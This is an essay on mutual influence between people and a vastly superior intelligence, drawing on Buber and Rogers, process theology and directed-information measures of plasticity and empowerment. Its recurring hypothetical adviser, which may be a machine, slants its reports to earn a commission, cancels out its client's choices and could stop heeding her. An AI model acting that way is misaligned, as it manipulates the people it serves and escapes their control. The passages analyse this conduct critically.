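# Whether influence can be mutual between humans and a vastly superior intelligence

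## What makes influence mutual

Influence between two parties is mutual when each makes some difference to the other. Friends influence each other, as do teachers and pupils, buyers and sellers, and governments and voters. The case is less clear when one party understands the other far better than the reverse. Theologians have long asked what people could give to a God who already knows what they will say. Philosophers ask related questions about manipulation and political power, and AI researchers now ask them about systems that both respond to and change people's preferences.

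In each of these cases, one party understands the other far better, and so can predict its thoughts and choices more accurately. We call that party the stronger one and the other the weaker one. These terms refer only to understanding, not to moral worth.

### Buber and Rogers on therapy

A human version of the problem came up in a public conversation between the philosopher Martin Buber and the psychologist Carl Rogers on 18 April 1957. They spoke at a three-day conference on Buber's work at the University of Michigan, according to the introduction to the transcript, *Dialogue between Martin Buber & Carl Rogers*. Buber was best known for *I and Thou* (1923), which distinguishes two ways of relating. In an "I-It" relation, a person treats the other as an object to use or classify. In an "I-Thou" relation, which rarely lasts long, two beings give themselves fully to each other. Rogers had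 developed person-centred therapy, in which the therapist is open about his own feelings and accepts the client unconditionally.

*Carl Rogers, Martin Buber, and Relationship* (Woods, 2014) follows the transcript closely on therapy. Rogers began by describing therapy that goes well. He enters the relation as a person in his own right, hides little, is willing to let the client be whoever he is, and senses fairly clearly how the client sees his own experience. If the client notices some of this, the two really meet, and the meeting changes both. Rogers wondered how this compared with I-Thou.

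Buber told Rogers in reply that therapist and client are "not equals and cannot be", and he listed ways in which their relationship is one-sided. The client comes to the therapist for help and cannot give the same help in return. The therapist takes far more interest in the client as a person than the client takes in him. Buber insisted most on the point that the therapist can see the client in a way the client cannot see him. The therapist experiences the session from both sides, while the client experiences it only from his own.

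This mattered greatly to Buber because of how he understood dialogue. In *The Life of Dialogue*, the philosopher Maurice Friedman identifies "experiencing the other side" as the essential element of genuine dialogue in Buber's sense. Buber thought only one of the two people in therapy can do this.

Rogers accepted that an observer would find the relation between therapist and client unequal, but he thought this outside view had nothing to do with the relation that heals people. He said that when a client really expresses himself, he gives the client's way of seeing life the same authority as his own, and they have "a meeting of two persons on an equal basis". Buber did not doubt that Rogers felt this, but replied that Rogers and the client were both looking only at the client and his experience, not at Rogers's experience.

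Later in the hour, Rogers and Buber came closer to agreement. Rogers asked whether the moment of real change, at least, was reciprocal, since he sees the client as the client is and the client senses this. Buber said the therapist gives the client what the client needs to stand on the same level as him, and that this lasts for minutes. Rogers preferred to say he gives the client permission to be. Buber agreed, and said no human being could give more than that.

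Commentators disagree about who was right. Woods, himself a therapist, finds both views valid but leans towards Rogers, based on his own practice. Friedman (2012), in *Dialogue Psychotherapy*, sides with Buber, arguing that therapist and patient can have equality of respect without "a complete mutuality of situation". Friedman also traces to Buber's thought a therapy from the psychiatrist Viktor von Weizsäcker, in which the therapist lets the patient change him. The dispute is therefore narrower than it looks, since a patient may affect the therapist a good deal while the two remain unequal in Buber's sense.

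The remaining dispute is whether to look for mutuality in the felt moment or in the whole situation. Rogers relied on his own experience, and he could see more of the situation than his client could. A good therapist is good at making people feel understood, so a client's sense of meeting an equal would not show that he had met one. That feeling may be what helps the client, but it is weak evidence about who influences whom, and it gets weaker as the therapist's skill grows.

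### When the gap is much wider

The inequality that Buber described has limits. Therapist and client are both human, and each can draw on his own life to guess at the other's. Either can also take the other role, since a client can train as a therapist and a therapist can be someone else's client, and clients surprise their therapists. Buber also tied the one-sidedness of such relations to a task that ends. He thought that once a pupil could experience the teacher's side, the teaching relation would break apart or turn into friendship.

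Now suppose these limits no longer apply. What people do still affects the stronger party, but it models them well enough to foresee most of what they will say to it. It can also steer them, which here means choosing its words and actions so that they will think, want or do a particular thing. People cannot experience the stronger party's side at all, and no amount of training will change that.

Arguments for and against calling this relation mutual can both start from true premises and still reach opposite conclusions, because "influence" means something different in each. The argument for is that the stronger party acts differently when people speak differently. The argument against is that the stronger party may have arranged what they would say.

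### The adviser and the two plans

A small example can separate the meanings. Each morning for a year, a person tells an adviser either "plan A" or "plan B", and the adviser acts on what she says. Its actions, and its reports of how they turned out, affect what she says the next morning. The plans concern her savings, so she has a balance to check at the end of the year. The adviser may be a human being, a firm or a machine, as long as it models her far better than she models it.

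The sentence "she influences the adviser" can then mean any of five things:

- Causal dependence: the adviser would have acted differently today if she had named the other plan.
- Information: the adviser learns something from her choice that it did not already know.
- Influence on the outcome: the balance at the end of the year, and not only the steps towards it, depends on what she chooses.
- A preference of her own: the wish behind her choice is hers, and the adviser did not plant it.
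- A secure hearing: the adviser could not simply stop listening to her.

Causal dependence is the easiest of the five to satisfy. Even a weathervane depends causally on the wind. Causal dependence can be fully present while any one of the other four is missing, as some changes to the example show.

Suppose a superintelligent adviser already knows which plan a person will name, but still waits for her to name it before carrying it out. What she says determines what the adviser does but gives it no new information.

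Even if the adviser is certain she will say "plan A", it still makes sense to ask what it would have done had she said "plan B". A waiter may be quite sure that a regular customer will order coffee, as she has every day for ten years. He still brings coffee because she orders it, and his certainty doesn't change the fact that he would bring tea if she asked for it. Most real predictors are less than certain anyway. An adviser that guesses right nine mornings in ten learns a little from her on most days and rather more on the day it is wrong, but its acts depend on her word equally on all ten.

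Her choices can fail to influence the outcome if the adviser offsets them. Each morning, she might choose between plan A, which moves £30 from her current account into savings, and plan B, which moves £10. If the adviser has decided that her savings should grow by £40 a day, it moves another £10 that evening after plan A, or another £30 after plan B. Her choice changes the size of both transfers, but all 2^365 possible sequences of choices over a year add £14,600 to her savings.

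Whether she influences the outcome also depends on which outcome is meant. If a bill is due at noon, the size of the morning transfer may matter more to her than the balance in December, and she has real control over the transfer. A claim that someone's choices make no difference in the end should therefore specify when the outcome is measured.

A harder problem arises when the adviser shapes the preference behind the choice. Suppose the adviser earns a commission on plan A. For a week it describes each loss under plan B to its client at length and mentions the losses under plan A in a single line. By Monday she wants plan A and asks for it. The adviser would have carried out plan B if she had asked for that instead, and her balance would have ended up different. Causal dependence and influence on the outcome are therefore both present, but she asked for what the adviser had led her to want.

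Every preference has causes outside the person who holds it, so having such causes doesn't make a preference any less her own. If an adviser changes what she wants by truthfully telling her that plan B has higher fees, few people would say that the new preference is any less hers. One way to judge whether a preference is her own is by whether the adviser slanted its reports. Another is by whether she would disown the preference if she learned how she came to have it. These tests can give different answers, because she might learn that the reports were slanted and still prefer plan A.

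A secure hearing differs from the other four in that even a complete record of the year might not show whether she had one. Two advisers might both act on her word every morning that year, the first because the bank won't move any money without her signature, and the second because it likes to ask her, though it has full control of the account. Their records may match, because neither adviser had a morning that year when it would rather not ask. On such a morning, the first would still need her signature, while the second could move the money without her.

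The five meanings are not ordered so that each requires the one before it. An adviser could note her choice every morning, learn a great deal about her from it, and still do exactly what it had already planned. She would give it information without affecting how it acts.

### Mutual influence and equal influence

Each of the five meanings also applies from the adviser to the person. Influence is mutual in a given sense when it exists in both directions, and equal when it is also the same size in both. A relation can therefore be mutual in one sense and one-way in another. For example, when the adviser knows beforehand what the person will say, causal dependence is mutual, because what she says changes what the adviser does, and that changes what she says next. But information flows only from the adviser to her.

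Influence can be mutual without being equal. Suppose an AI adviser's reports change a user's choice on 200 mornings a year, while her choice changes what the adviser does on only 5. Their influence on each other is mutual but very unequal. If the ratio were 4,000 to 1 instead of 40 to 1, her influence would be trivial for most purposes, but the relation would be one-way only if one side had no influence at all. The theologian Loomer (1976) draws a similar distinction in *Two Conceptions of Power*. He calls power "nonmutual" when it alters one party and leaves the other unaffected, and he treats inequality as a basic feature of all experience. Buber also separated mutuality from equality when he wrote about schools. Teacher and pupil are not equals, but he thought a teacher can educate pupils only by building "real mutuality" with them, according to the chapter *Education* in Friedman's study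 of him.

Comparing the sizes of two influences requires a common measure, and the answer can change with the measure. A person pulls on the Earth exactly as hard as the Earth pulls on her, so the influence is equal in force, but the Earth moves far too little for anyone to notice. Similarly, one remark from the person being advised might change many of the adviser's acts and make no difference to her balance. For some of the five senses, it is not obvious that any scale exists. One can count the mornings on which her word changed the adviser's act, but it is much less clear what it would mean for her wishes to be twice as much her own as the adviser's are its own.

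Rogers and Buber look closer in these terms. Rogers said that therapy changes both people, which is a claim about mutual influence. Buber objected that the two people do not see each other equally well or need each other equally. His objections concern the size of the influence and do not refute Rogers's claim. They still disagreed about the moment of change itself, when Rogers insisted that therapist and client were also equal.

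The therapist and client can each walk away, but the person and the adviser may not both be able to. By the end of the year she may rely on the adviser too heavily to ignore it, even if it has full control of the account and could stop asking her tomorrow. She would then have to keep listening to the adviser, with no assurance that it would keep listening to her.

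## How process theology says the world affects God

Process theologians hold that God cannot avoid being affected by the world. Everything that happens enters God's experience and changes what God does next. The idea comes from the philosophers Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947) and Charles Hartshorne (1897–2000). Both thought that God is by nature in a give-and-take relationship with the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Theism*. If they were right, people inevitably influence a being that understands them perfectly.

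### Aquinas on one-way relations

Whitehead and Hartshorne were opposing a view that Thomas Aquinas set out in the thirteenth century. Aquinas believed that God never changes. But people call God "Lord", and nobody can be a lord before he has subjects, so God seems to have become something new when creatures began to exist. Aquinas addressed this puzzle in the *Summa Theologica* article *Whether names which imply relation to creatures are predicated of God temporally?*, where he sorted relations into three kinds.

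Some relations exist only in thought. Someone who says that a thing is the same as itself is considering one thing twice and relating it to itself. Other relations are real on both sides, such as those between father and son or double and half. The third kind is real on only one side. When an animal turns round, a column that was on its left can end up on its right without the column changing. Similarly, learning about a stone changes the person but not the stone.

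Aquinas thought God was like the column. Creatures are really related to God, but God's relation to them exists only in how humans think about it. When the first creature came to exist, God became its Lord without changing. Aquinas thought God was still really its Lord, because the creature really is subject to God.

McWhorter (2012), in *Aquinas on God's Relation to the World*, explains which problems Aquinas avoids by denying that creating the world put something real into God. If it did, either creation would be eternal, as God is, or God would contain something that began in time, and Aquinas could accept neither.

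Aquinas thought God knows about events because God causes them, whereas people know about events partly because the events happen. This let him avoid an apparent problem with the comparison to knowledge: the knower changes in the example of the stone, so knowing creatures would seem to change God. On his view, God knows every word of a prayer without learning anything from it or being changed by it.

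### Hartshorne's argument from knowledge

Hartshorne thought that Aquinas's position contradicted itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with a bird, and it can be set out in five steps:

1. Some facts about the world could have been otherwise. A certain bird is singing now, but it might have been asleep.
2. God knows every fact and is never mistaken.
3. If the bird had been asleep, God would have known that it was asleep.
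4. God's knowledge could therefore have been different from what it is.
5. God's knowledge is something in God, so something in God could have been different.

Aquinas held that nothing in God could be other than it is, so he had to reject the conclusion. In Hartshorne's view, God would have noticed the bird and been right about it either way, but the fact God knew would have been different.

Hartshorne saw only two other ways for a believer in God to avoid the conclusion. Aristotle denied that God knows the world, which removes step 2. Spinoza denied that anything could have been otherwise, which removes step 1. Few Christians would want to accept either view.

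The philosopher William Lane Craig made a similar argument against Aquinas in 2000. McWhorter reports that Craig saw the issue as whether God would have been different if the world had been different, not whether God changes. McWhorter defends Aquinas by drawing on the tradition Aquinas inherited and his writing about God's knowledge, will and love. But McWhorter declines to discuss imagined alternative worlds, because he finds that method somewhat foreign to Aquinas's thinking. His defence therefore leaves Craig's argument largely unanswered, since that argument compares possible worlds.

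Other defenders of Aquinas reject step 5. Pruss (2021), in *Divine simplicity and knowledge of contingent truth*, says their only available reply is that God's beliefs about such facts are not intrinsic features of God. An intrinsic feature is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. A stone's mass is intrinsic, but being the largest stone in the field is not, because someone could bring in a larger stone without changing the first. If God's knowledge that horses exist is also not intrinsic, God could be intrinsically the same in a world without horses and still know something different.

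Pruss points out that what humans believe also depends partly on things outside them. He imagines an alien that alters cows to look and behave just like horses. Someone who grew up among these animals might have the same inner experience as a person looking at a horse, but she would not be thinking about horses. Still, Pruss calls God's contingent beliefs the hardest problem for divine simplicity, the doctrine that God has no parts or separable features, and says the difficult task is making the reply more plausible.

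Schmid and Mullins (2021), in *The aloneness argument against classical theism*, consider the possibility that God created nothing. They argue that God would then know that nothing else existed, a contingent truth, since God could have created something. This knowledge would have to be wholly intrinsic to God, because there would be nothing outside God for it to depend on. Pawl and Grant (2021), in *The Aloneness Argument fails*, deny that this shows any inconsistency in classical theism. Huneeus (2024), in *Divine Simplicity and the Theory of Action*, argues that God could will different things without any intrinsic difference, but grants that difficulties remain with God's knowledge.

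Even if this reply works, it does not give people much influence. They would change what is true of God without affecting God, just as the animal changes which side of it the column is on.

Hartshorne's argument also falls short because it shows that God would have been different if the bird had been asleep, but not that the bird caused the difference. A novelist would know a different plot if she had written one, but she does not learn the plot from her characters. Aquinas thought God knows the world in roughly this way, as its author. To show that creatures influence God, Hartshorne still had to show that they settle some things that God does not.

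### Whitehead's loop

Whitehead thought that creatures do settle some things, and that this is part of being real. In his philosophy the world consists of momentary events, which he called actual entities. Each one takes in the events before it and forms itself out of them. He described this as feeling and deciding, though he did not think most events are conscious. A person or a stone is a long series of such events.

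Whitehead's God takes in events too, and has two sides. The primordial nature is God's grasp of everything that could possibly happen, and it never changes. The consequent nature is the side that receives what actually does happen, and it is always growing. God and the world influence each other in a loop with four stages:

1. An event settles itself, using what the past has given it and a possibility that God has offered.
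2. God receives the finished event into the consequent nature, including how it felt, and never loses it.
3. God compares what has happened with what is possible.
4. God offers the next event an initial aim, which is a possibility suited to the situation as it now stands.

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother and is deciding whether to telephone him. If she calls and he is cold to her, her best possibility then may be to stay patient. If she doesn't call, it may be to write to him instead. God can't offer her the possibility of being patient on a call she never made, so what she does changes what God offers. Whitehead's events are far shorter than a telephone call, but the example shows the pattern.

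Davis (2025), in *Whiteheadian Suggestions for Process Theology*, describes God and each event as exchanging gifts. God starts each event by giving it the chance to create itself, and what the event makes of itself is its gift back to God. Alston's *Hartshorne and Aquinas* compares Hartshorne's view with the classical one. On Hartshorne's view, God is internally related to creatures both by knowing them and by acting towards them. An internal relation is one that makes a difference to the thing that has it. By contrast, the column in Aquinas's example has only an external relation to the animal.

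Some critics doubt that God could receive everything creatures experience. *Is Divine Relativity Possible?* argues that a being with perfect knowledge could not share the experience of ignorance, and asks what death could mean to a being that cannot die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartshorne answered that God feels how people feel without feeling as they feel. Similarly, a person can vividly remember being afraid without being afraid now.

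That answer weakens the claim that God fully shares human life, but human life can still influence God, because a remembered fear can still change what someone does. The relation also remains one-sided in the way Buber saw in therapy, since God experiences the human side but people do not experience God's side in anything like the same way.

### A fixed character and changing states

Many believers would be uneasy about a God whom people could change, since a God who could become kinder might presumably also become crueller. Hartshorne's answer was to separate what God is always like from the particular state God is in. To illustrate, he compared the statement that he himself would exist tomorrow with the statement that he would exist tomorrow and hear a blue jay call at noon. The second statement adds something that the first leaves open, because he could exist without hearing the bird.

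Hartshorne held that God cannot fail to exist or to be supremely loving and knowing, so nothing people do can change God's existence or character. But what God knows and feels at a given moment depends partly on what creatures have done, and everything people do affects it.

God's changing states make influence mutual if they affect what God offers. If they didn't, God would be like an adviser that notes a person's choice every morning and then does what it had already planned. God's fixed character doesn't rule out a response. A good judge's commitment to the law stays the same from one trial to the next, but her verdicts change with the evidence.

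However, people cannot change what Hartshorne's God values, although God helps to shape what they want by offering them aims. Friends, by contrast, often change what each other cares about over many years.

Hartshorne could reply that this is no great loss. A child can influence a good parent even though she can't talk the parent out of loving her. That seems right about love, but the example works because parent and child agree that she should be loved. Someone who thought God was wrong about what is good for her could change God's next offer by refusing the present one, but she could never persuade God that she was right.

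### Loomer's two kinds of power

Hartshorne disagreed with the many theologians who assumed that a perfect being would not be open to influence because such openness sounds like a weakness. He thought they had failed to look at ordinary life. Listening is passive and speaking is active, but we don't usually admire people who speak without listening.

Loomer developed this into a theory of power in a 1975 lecture in Chicago. He distinguished unilateral power, which he also called linear power, from relational power. Unilateral power is the ability to produce the effects one wants on other people or things, ideally while they affect oneself as little as possible. Relational power is the ability both to influence others and to let them influence oneself. He thought the traditional Catholic conception of God was the clearest example of unilateral power.

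Loomer warned that unilateral power can work by persuasion as well as by force, and that the person using it may sincerely want what is good for the other. The power is unilateral because one party has already decided what that good is. Suppose a father has decided that his daughter should study law. He never shouts at her or threatens her, and he pays for her to visit three law schools. He may love her very much, but he is still trying to persuade her to accept a plan that she had no part in making.

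Loomer's most unusual claim is that the capacity to be influenced is a form of power. He pointed out that absorbing an effect takes strength, as listening calmly to harsh criticism does. But his main reason was about value. He thought a person who can take in someone else's feelings and values without losing herself has greater "size," as he called it, than a person who has to keep others out.

This is a claim about what deserves admiration, as Loomer more or less acknowledged when he called "power" a value term. It is a poor guide to how much influence the other party has. A very secure person may be able to listen to anything because nothing she hears is likely to change what she does. Loomer meant a more demanding kind of listening, which may transform the listener, but an outside observer could find it hard to tell the two apart.

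Loomer defines mutuality more precisely as a relation in which whichever thing influences the other can in turn be influenced by it "at a later stage of itself". He adds in a footnote that mutuality is therefore never simultaneous. One party acts, the other responds, and the response reaches the first party later, as in an exchange of letters.

This definition fits Hartshorne's God better than Whitehead's. Hartshorne thought of God as a series of states, so God always has a later stage for creatures to influence. Whitehead thought of God as a single actual entity, and in his system no actual entity lasts through a series of states. Loomer says that a momentary event has to finish before it can influence anything else, which is hard to apply to a God who never finishes. The theologian David Ray Griffin, who agreed with Whitehead on much, called the idea of God as a single entity Whitehead's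 "greatest blunder".

### Whose decision does God receive?

In process theology, God receives each creature's decision but also helps to form the creature, by supplying the aim from which each event starts. This is a difficulty for the claim that the world affects God, because part of what God receives came from God. Similarly, a teacher who wrote the opening sentence of every pupil's essay, tailored to that pupil, would learn something about their thinking from the essays, but some of what he read would be his own writing.

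Offering an initial aim is also a kind of steering, because God chooses the aim hoping that the event will go a particular way. Loomer's warning about unilateral power therefore applies to the God of process theology, who persuades, means well, and has a good in view before the event begins. Loomer said that relational power does not try to control the other person, even indirectly by guiding the relationship. It isn't obvious that a God who provides the starting point of every event meets that standard.

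Process theologians say that an event can modify the aim it receives. In Whitehead's philosophy, nothing else wholly determines an event, though the event's own contribution may be small. Loomer says a person's life consists of deciding what to make of what she has received. Davis quotes Whitehead on the ideals that people aim at and achieve, and those they deface.

Even a small amount of independence can add up. If a person makes 300 important decisions in her life and has a 1% chance of departing from God's aim each time, whatever she did before, there is about a 95% chance that she will depart from it at least once. Everything God offers her afterwards has to start from the situation that departure created.

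Hartshorne had a more general argument that God cannot make a creature's decision. Suppose God decides to love someone, and she decides to accept that love. Neither of them alone decided the combined result. If God had decided both parts, accepting would no longer be her decision.

Contracts are a more familiar example. One party can offer terms but cannot make the agreement alone. Griffin used the term "omnipotence fallacy" for the assumption that an all-powerful being could bring about any state of affairs that involves no contradiction. An agreement between two parties involves no contradiction, but it still requires both of them.

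People who think that God could make a creature's free decisions have compared creatures to people under hypnosis and characters in a novel, among other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that all such comparisons face the same dilemma. A hypnotist does not completely determine what his subject decides, while a novelist does completely determine what her characters decide, but they are not real people.

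Aquinas would have rejected this argument because he thought a free decision could have two complete explanations, the person's own will and God's will. God causes both what she decides and her deciding it freely. If that is possible, then B can be entirely her decision and entirely God's doing, and Hartshorne's argument fails. Hartshorne thought it was impossible because two free wills must be able to conflict. He also argued that Aquinas's view would make God responsible for the crimes that people freely commit. This seems to be their central disagreement, and the argument about A and B doesn't settle it because it assumes that a decision cannot fully belong to two parties.

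Hartshorne's argument also leaves open how much of the result belongs to the creature. A pupil who adds a single word to her teacher's essay makes a contribution the teacher could not have made for her, but she has written little of it.

The argument also doesn't show that the wish behind her decision is her own. Process theologians can at least distinguish God from the adviser who earned a commission on plan A. Hartshorne said that God benefits from the good of creatures, but never in a way that conflicts with it. God therefore has no reason to slant the offer against the person who receives it. This answers the charge that God exploits people, but it doesn't show that God refrains from influencing their preferences.

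### Persuasion and coercion

Process theologians often say that God acts by persuasion rather than coercion. Whitehead found the idea in Plato's later work and called it one of the greatest intellectual discoveries in the history of religion. Whether it answers the worry about steering depends on what "coercion" means.

In the technical sense, to coerce someone is to be the sole cause of her decision. Process theologians believe nobody can do this. A robber who demands a wallet at knifepoint does not coerce his victim in this sense, because the victim still decides to hand it over. A fraudster who talks a pensioner out of her savings does not coerce her either. If persuasion is simply the absence of coercion, then the robber and the fraudster persuade people, as God does.

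"Persuade" and "coerce" are more useful in their ordinary senses. To persuade people is to convince them to do something willingly, and to coerce them is to force them to do it against their will. The theologian John Cobb wrote in 1969 that he used force on his children only as a last resort, and that it was a sign he was powerless in every way that mattered. But a fraudster also persuades in the ordinary sense, since his victim hands over her savings willingly after he has changed what she wants. The distinction between persuasion and coercion therefore doesn't separate honest advisers from manipulative ones.

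The philosopher David Basinger objected in 1988 that persuasion is not always better than force. Sometimes people have a duty to use force, which is why societies have police. A God who could both persuade and coerce would therefore be greater than one who could only persuade.

Hartshorne agreed that force is sometimes right, and in 1941 he wrote of the Nazi threat that "Freedom must not be free to destroy freedom." But he thought that only beings with a particular location in the world can use force in the ordinary sense. A police officer stops an attacker by using her own body to restrain his. God has no such body among other bodies, and influences a large object only by influencing each of the tiny events that make it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that God, unlike a police officer, would have to break the laws of nature to intervene by force.

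This reply explains why the God of process theology cannot use force, but it does not show that a God who could use force would be less great. But Basinger's objection is about which God is more worthy of worship. The inability is an advantage for mutual influence, because if God could make people's decisions for them but held back, their share in what happens would depend on God continuing to hold back.

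In Hartshorne's theology, the laws of nature result from a decision by God, and no creature is free to cancel them. Barry Whitney concluded in 1985 that God does coerce creatures to that extent. Hartshorne held that God sets limits within which creatures are free, and that they could not act at all without an ordered world, which no creature could have provided.

Hartshorne was probably right that people need some fixed order to do anything. Nobody could decide to phone her brother if telephones behaved differently every minute. But Whitney's point still shows a limit to people's influence on God. They influence what God offers within the laws of nature, but they had no say in what those laws would be.

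### The three premises

The mutual influence that process theologians describe rests on three premises:

- God cannot fail to receive what happens.
- Every creature partly determines itself, so the future is open even to God.
- What God receives alters what God offers next.

Whitehead and Hartshorne thought God cannot avoid being affected by people, so people can be sure of being heard. Some other theologians also believe that people affect God, but only because God has chosen to be open to influence. Whitehead and Hartshorne based their view on what a perfect being and a real relation are, so their reasoning does not apply to every stronger being, since one might understand people extremely well and still ignore them.

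In process theology, people can tell God something new because the future is open. Process theologians say that God knows everything there is to know, but that a decision nobody has made yet is not there to be known. Hartshorne went further and said that even possibilities are partly vague. According to *Continuity, Possibility, and Omniscience*, he thought that before a particular shade of blue existed, God could have known that new shades of blue were possible but not exactly what they would be. If God had middle knowledge, which is knowledge of what every possible free creature would choose in every possible situation, God would learn nothing from anyone's choices.

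How much God can learn from people's decisions depends on how open the future is. God knows the laws of nature, the whole of the past, and how past decisions have narrowed what can happen next. Someone who has apologised after every quarrel for forty years still has to decide whether to apologise after the next one, but God would have a good idea of what they will do.

Under the third premise, God also responds to everything God takes in, so the woman who did not telephone her brother finds different possibilities in front of her the next day. Process theologians also believe that people can use their freedom to disappoint God, and that the harm they do may be real and lasting. Whitehead said that there is a tragedy which even God does not escape, so he cannot have thought that God's next offer would always put things right.

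## What a perfect predictor still receives from the person it predicts

Process theologians think the future is open, so they can say that God learns from people. But a stronger party might be able to foresee nearly everything a person will say. The better its forecasts are, the less it learns from her words, though it may still act on every one of them. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a way to measure how much the stronger party learns from her words, but measuring how much they affect it takes a different method.

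### Surprise in bits

One bit is what someone learns by finding out how a fair coin landed. Less likely events carry more information: an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. A one-in-four event carries two bits, and a certain event carries none. The entropy of a choice is the average number of bits it carries, with each option weighted by its probability:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Suppose the adviser from the earlier example is 90% sure each morning which of two plans its client will name. When she names the expected plan, it learns 0.15 bits. When she names the other one, it learns 3.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The same sum for other levels of accuracy gives these figures:

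| Accuracy of the forecast | Bits when it is right | Bits when it is wrong | Average per morning | Total over 365 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 365 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 171 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 | 29 |
| 100% | 0 | never happens | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the adviser carries out whichever plan she names, so the causal dependence of the adviser's action on her choice stays the same, even though the information the adviser gains from hearing that choice falls from one bit to zero.

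The figures in the table are for an adviser that is equally confident every morning. An adviser that was certain on four mornings out of five and had to guess on the fifth would also be right 90% of the time, but would learn only 0.2 bits a morning on average. An adviser that is right 90% of the time and knows how reliable its forecasts are can learn at most 0.47 bits a morning on average.

Even if the last column shows a zero, the adviser may have had to learn her habits from her earlier. If she follows one of 1,024 equally likely habits, and each habit fixes all her choices, then her choices can give the adviser at most 10 bits in total, however many years she speaks. It might receive all 10 in the first few weeks and nothing afterwards.

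### Which way the information goes

Entropy alone is not enough to measure influence when two parties keep answering each other, because one may only be repeating the other. Suppose the adviser tosses a coin each evening to decide which of two plans to recommend, and the client asks for that plan the next morning. The mutual information between her requests and its recommendations, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is one bit a day. But mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot show who is following whom.

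Directed information, which the engineer James Massey introduced in 1990, takes account of the order of events. If X₁, X₂ and so on are her words, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the adviser's acts, the directed information from her to the adviser is:

I(X → Y) = I(X₁; Y₁) + I(X₁, X₂; Y₂ | Y₁) + I(X₁, X₂, X₃; Y₃ | Y₁, Y₂) + …

Each term covers one day. It measures how much less uncertain the adviser's act is to someone who knows all its earlier acts once they also know everything she has said so far. In the coin example, her words don't help predict the next recommendation, so the directed information from her to the adviser is zero. From the adviser to her, it is one bit a day. The two directed amounts add up to the mutual information, as long as the calculation accounts for who speaks first each day.

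### Plasticity and empowerment

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses directed information to define two capacities of an agent. In the paper's model, an agent and its environment take turns sending each other signals from two finite lists. The agent's signals are its actions, and the environment's are the agent's observations.

- Plasticity is the directed information from the agent's observations to its actions. It measures how much what the agent observes influences what it does.
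- Empowerment is the directed information from the agent's actions to its later observations. It measures how much the agent influences what it will observe.

Massey's formula requires both sequences to start at the beginning and have the same length. Abel and colleagues generalised it to measure either quantity over any stretch of time. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity, and neither does one whose actions depend only on the date or on its own past actions.

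An agent's environment can be another agent. If the adviser is the agent, its client is its environment, and the plans she tells it are its observations.

Abel and colleagues' first main result is that one party's plasticity equals the other party's empowerment. In their model, an agent and an environment each take in the history of the exchange and produce a signal, so the proof only has to swap the labels to turn one party's plasticity into the other's empowerment. They illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, which increases her empowerment and gives Bob more to respond to.

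The result shows that responsiveness is a property of a pair. For example, a client has no empowerment over an adviser that ignores her, however well she speaks. Because the result follows from the definitions, it doesn't reveal anything new about people or machines.

A client with high empowerment also may not get the result she wants. When the adviser topped up every transfer to £40 a day, its client had empowerment over the transfers but no influence on her final balance.

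### The trade-off between influencing and learning

Their second main result concerns one agent's own plasticity and empowerment. Over the same stretch of an exchange, the two cannot add up to more than the exchange can carry. If both parties send n signals, and the shorter of the two lists has k possible signals on it, then:

plasticity + empowerment ≤ n × log₂ k

Suppose the client names one of two plans each morning for a year. Her choices carry at most 365 bits of information. If the adviser's earlier acts explain 300 of those bits, at most 65 remain to influence what it does later. An adviser that steered her completely would get no new information from her answers, because they would only reflect what it had already done.

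Abel and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random. In the rightmost room, the mouse has complete control of the light. The mouse can learn most in the leftmost room, where it has no control. In the rightmost room, it learns nothing from seeing the light come on, since it already knows that it pulled the lever.

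The result is much narrower than a trade-off across whole relationships, so it doesn't imply that a very powerful party must be a poor listener. It therefore counts less than it seems to against Loomer, who admired people with a great capacity both to influence others and to be influenced by them.

It applies only when both quantities cover the same period. An adviser could let its client's choices guide it in January and then steer her in February. Abel and colleagues note that agents may alternate in this way.

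The limit also depends on how much the parties can say to each other. A morning's exchange can carry one bit with two plans, and 10 bits with 1,024 plans on each side. In the larger exchange, the adviser could have five bits of plasticity and five of empowerment, each more than the two-plan exchange could carry in total. A stronger party could therefore hear more from people, without giving up its own influence, by letting them say more.

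The result also doesn't show that an agent with little plasticity must have a lot of empowerment, since two parties who ignore each other have neither. Empowerment here covers only what the agent observes through this exchange, so the calculation leaves out, for example, an adviser's power to empty its client's account.

In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) derived an equation for finding the behaviour that maximises an agent's plasticity over time, and tested it in small simulated worlds. In the smallest, which had two states and two actions, plasticity could not exceed one bit per step. The agent ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

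Another of Lucas and Precup's worlds had two rooms. In one, every move took the agent to a random square, while in the other its moves worked normally. The agent headed for the random room. Lucas and Precup call their work preliminary, and their equation does not exactly match the directed-information definition. But the result shows why plasticity is a poor measure of good listening, because an adviser that maximised it would prefer a client who made each day's decision by tossing a coin to one who thought carefully and usually reached the same sensible answer.

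### A completely predictable person

Abel and colleagues also point out that an agent has zero plasticity in any deterministic environment, meaning one where the history of the exchange fully determines the next signal.

Suppose the client asks for plan A on the first morning, plan B on the second, and keeps alternating all year. The adviser carries out every request, yet the directed information from her to the adviser is zero because the history already determines what she will say. The adviser's plasticity and the client's empowerment are therefore also zero.

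Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem puzzling. They explain that a deterministic environment could not have turned out differently, so the agent has no alternatives to respond to.

However, they also follow the computer scientist Philippe Capdepuy in distinguishing what an agent does from what it could do. The client's empowerment is zero given how she chooses now, but it would be one bit a morning if she tossed a coin instead. Her potential empowerment is the highest figure she could reach by any way of choosing available to her. If she is able to toss a coin, that figure is above zero even if she never does.

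How predictable she is also depends on whose knowledge is used to predict her. The table above is based on everything the adviser knows before she speaks, whatever the source. Directed information is based only on the record of the exchange, and it assumes that someone could draw every possible conclusion from that record. The two approaches can give very different answers.

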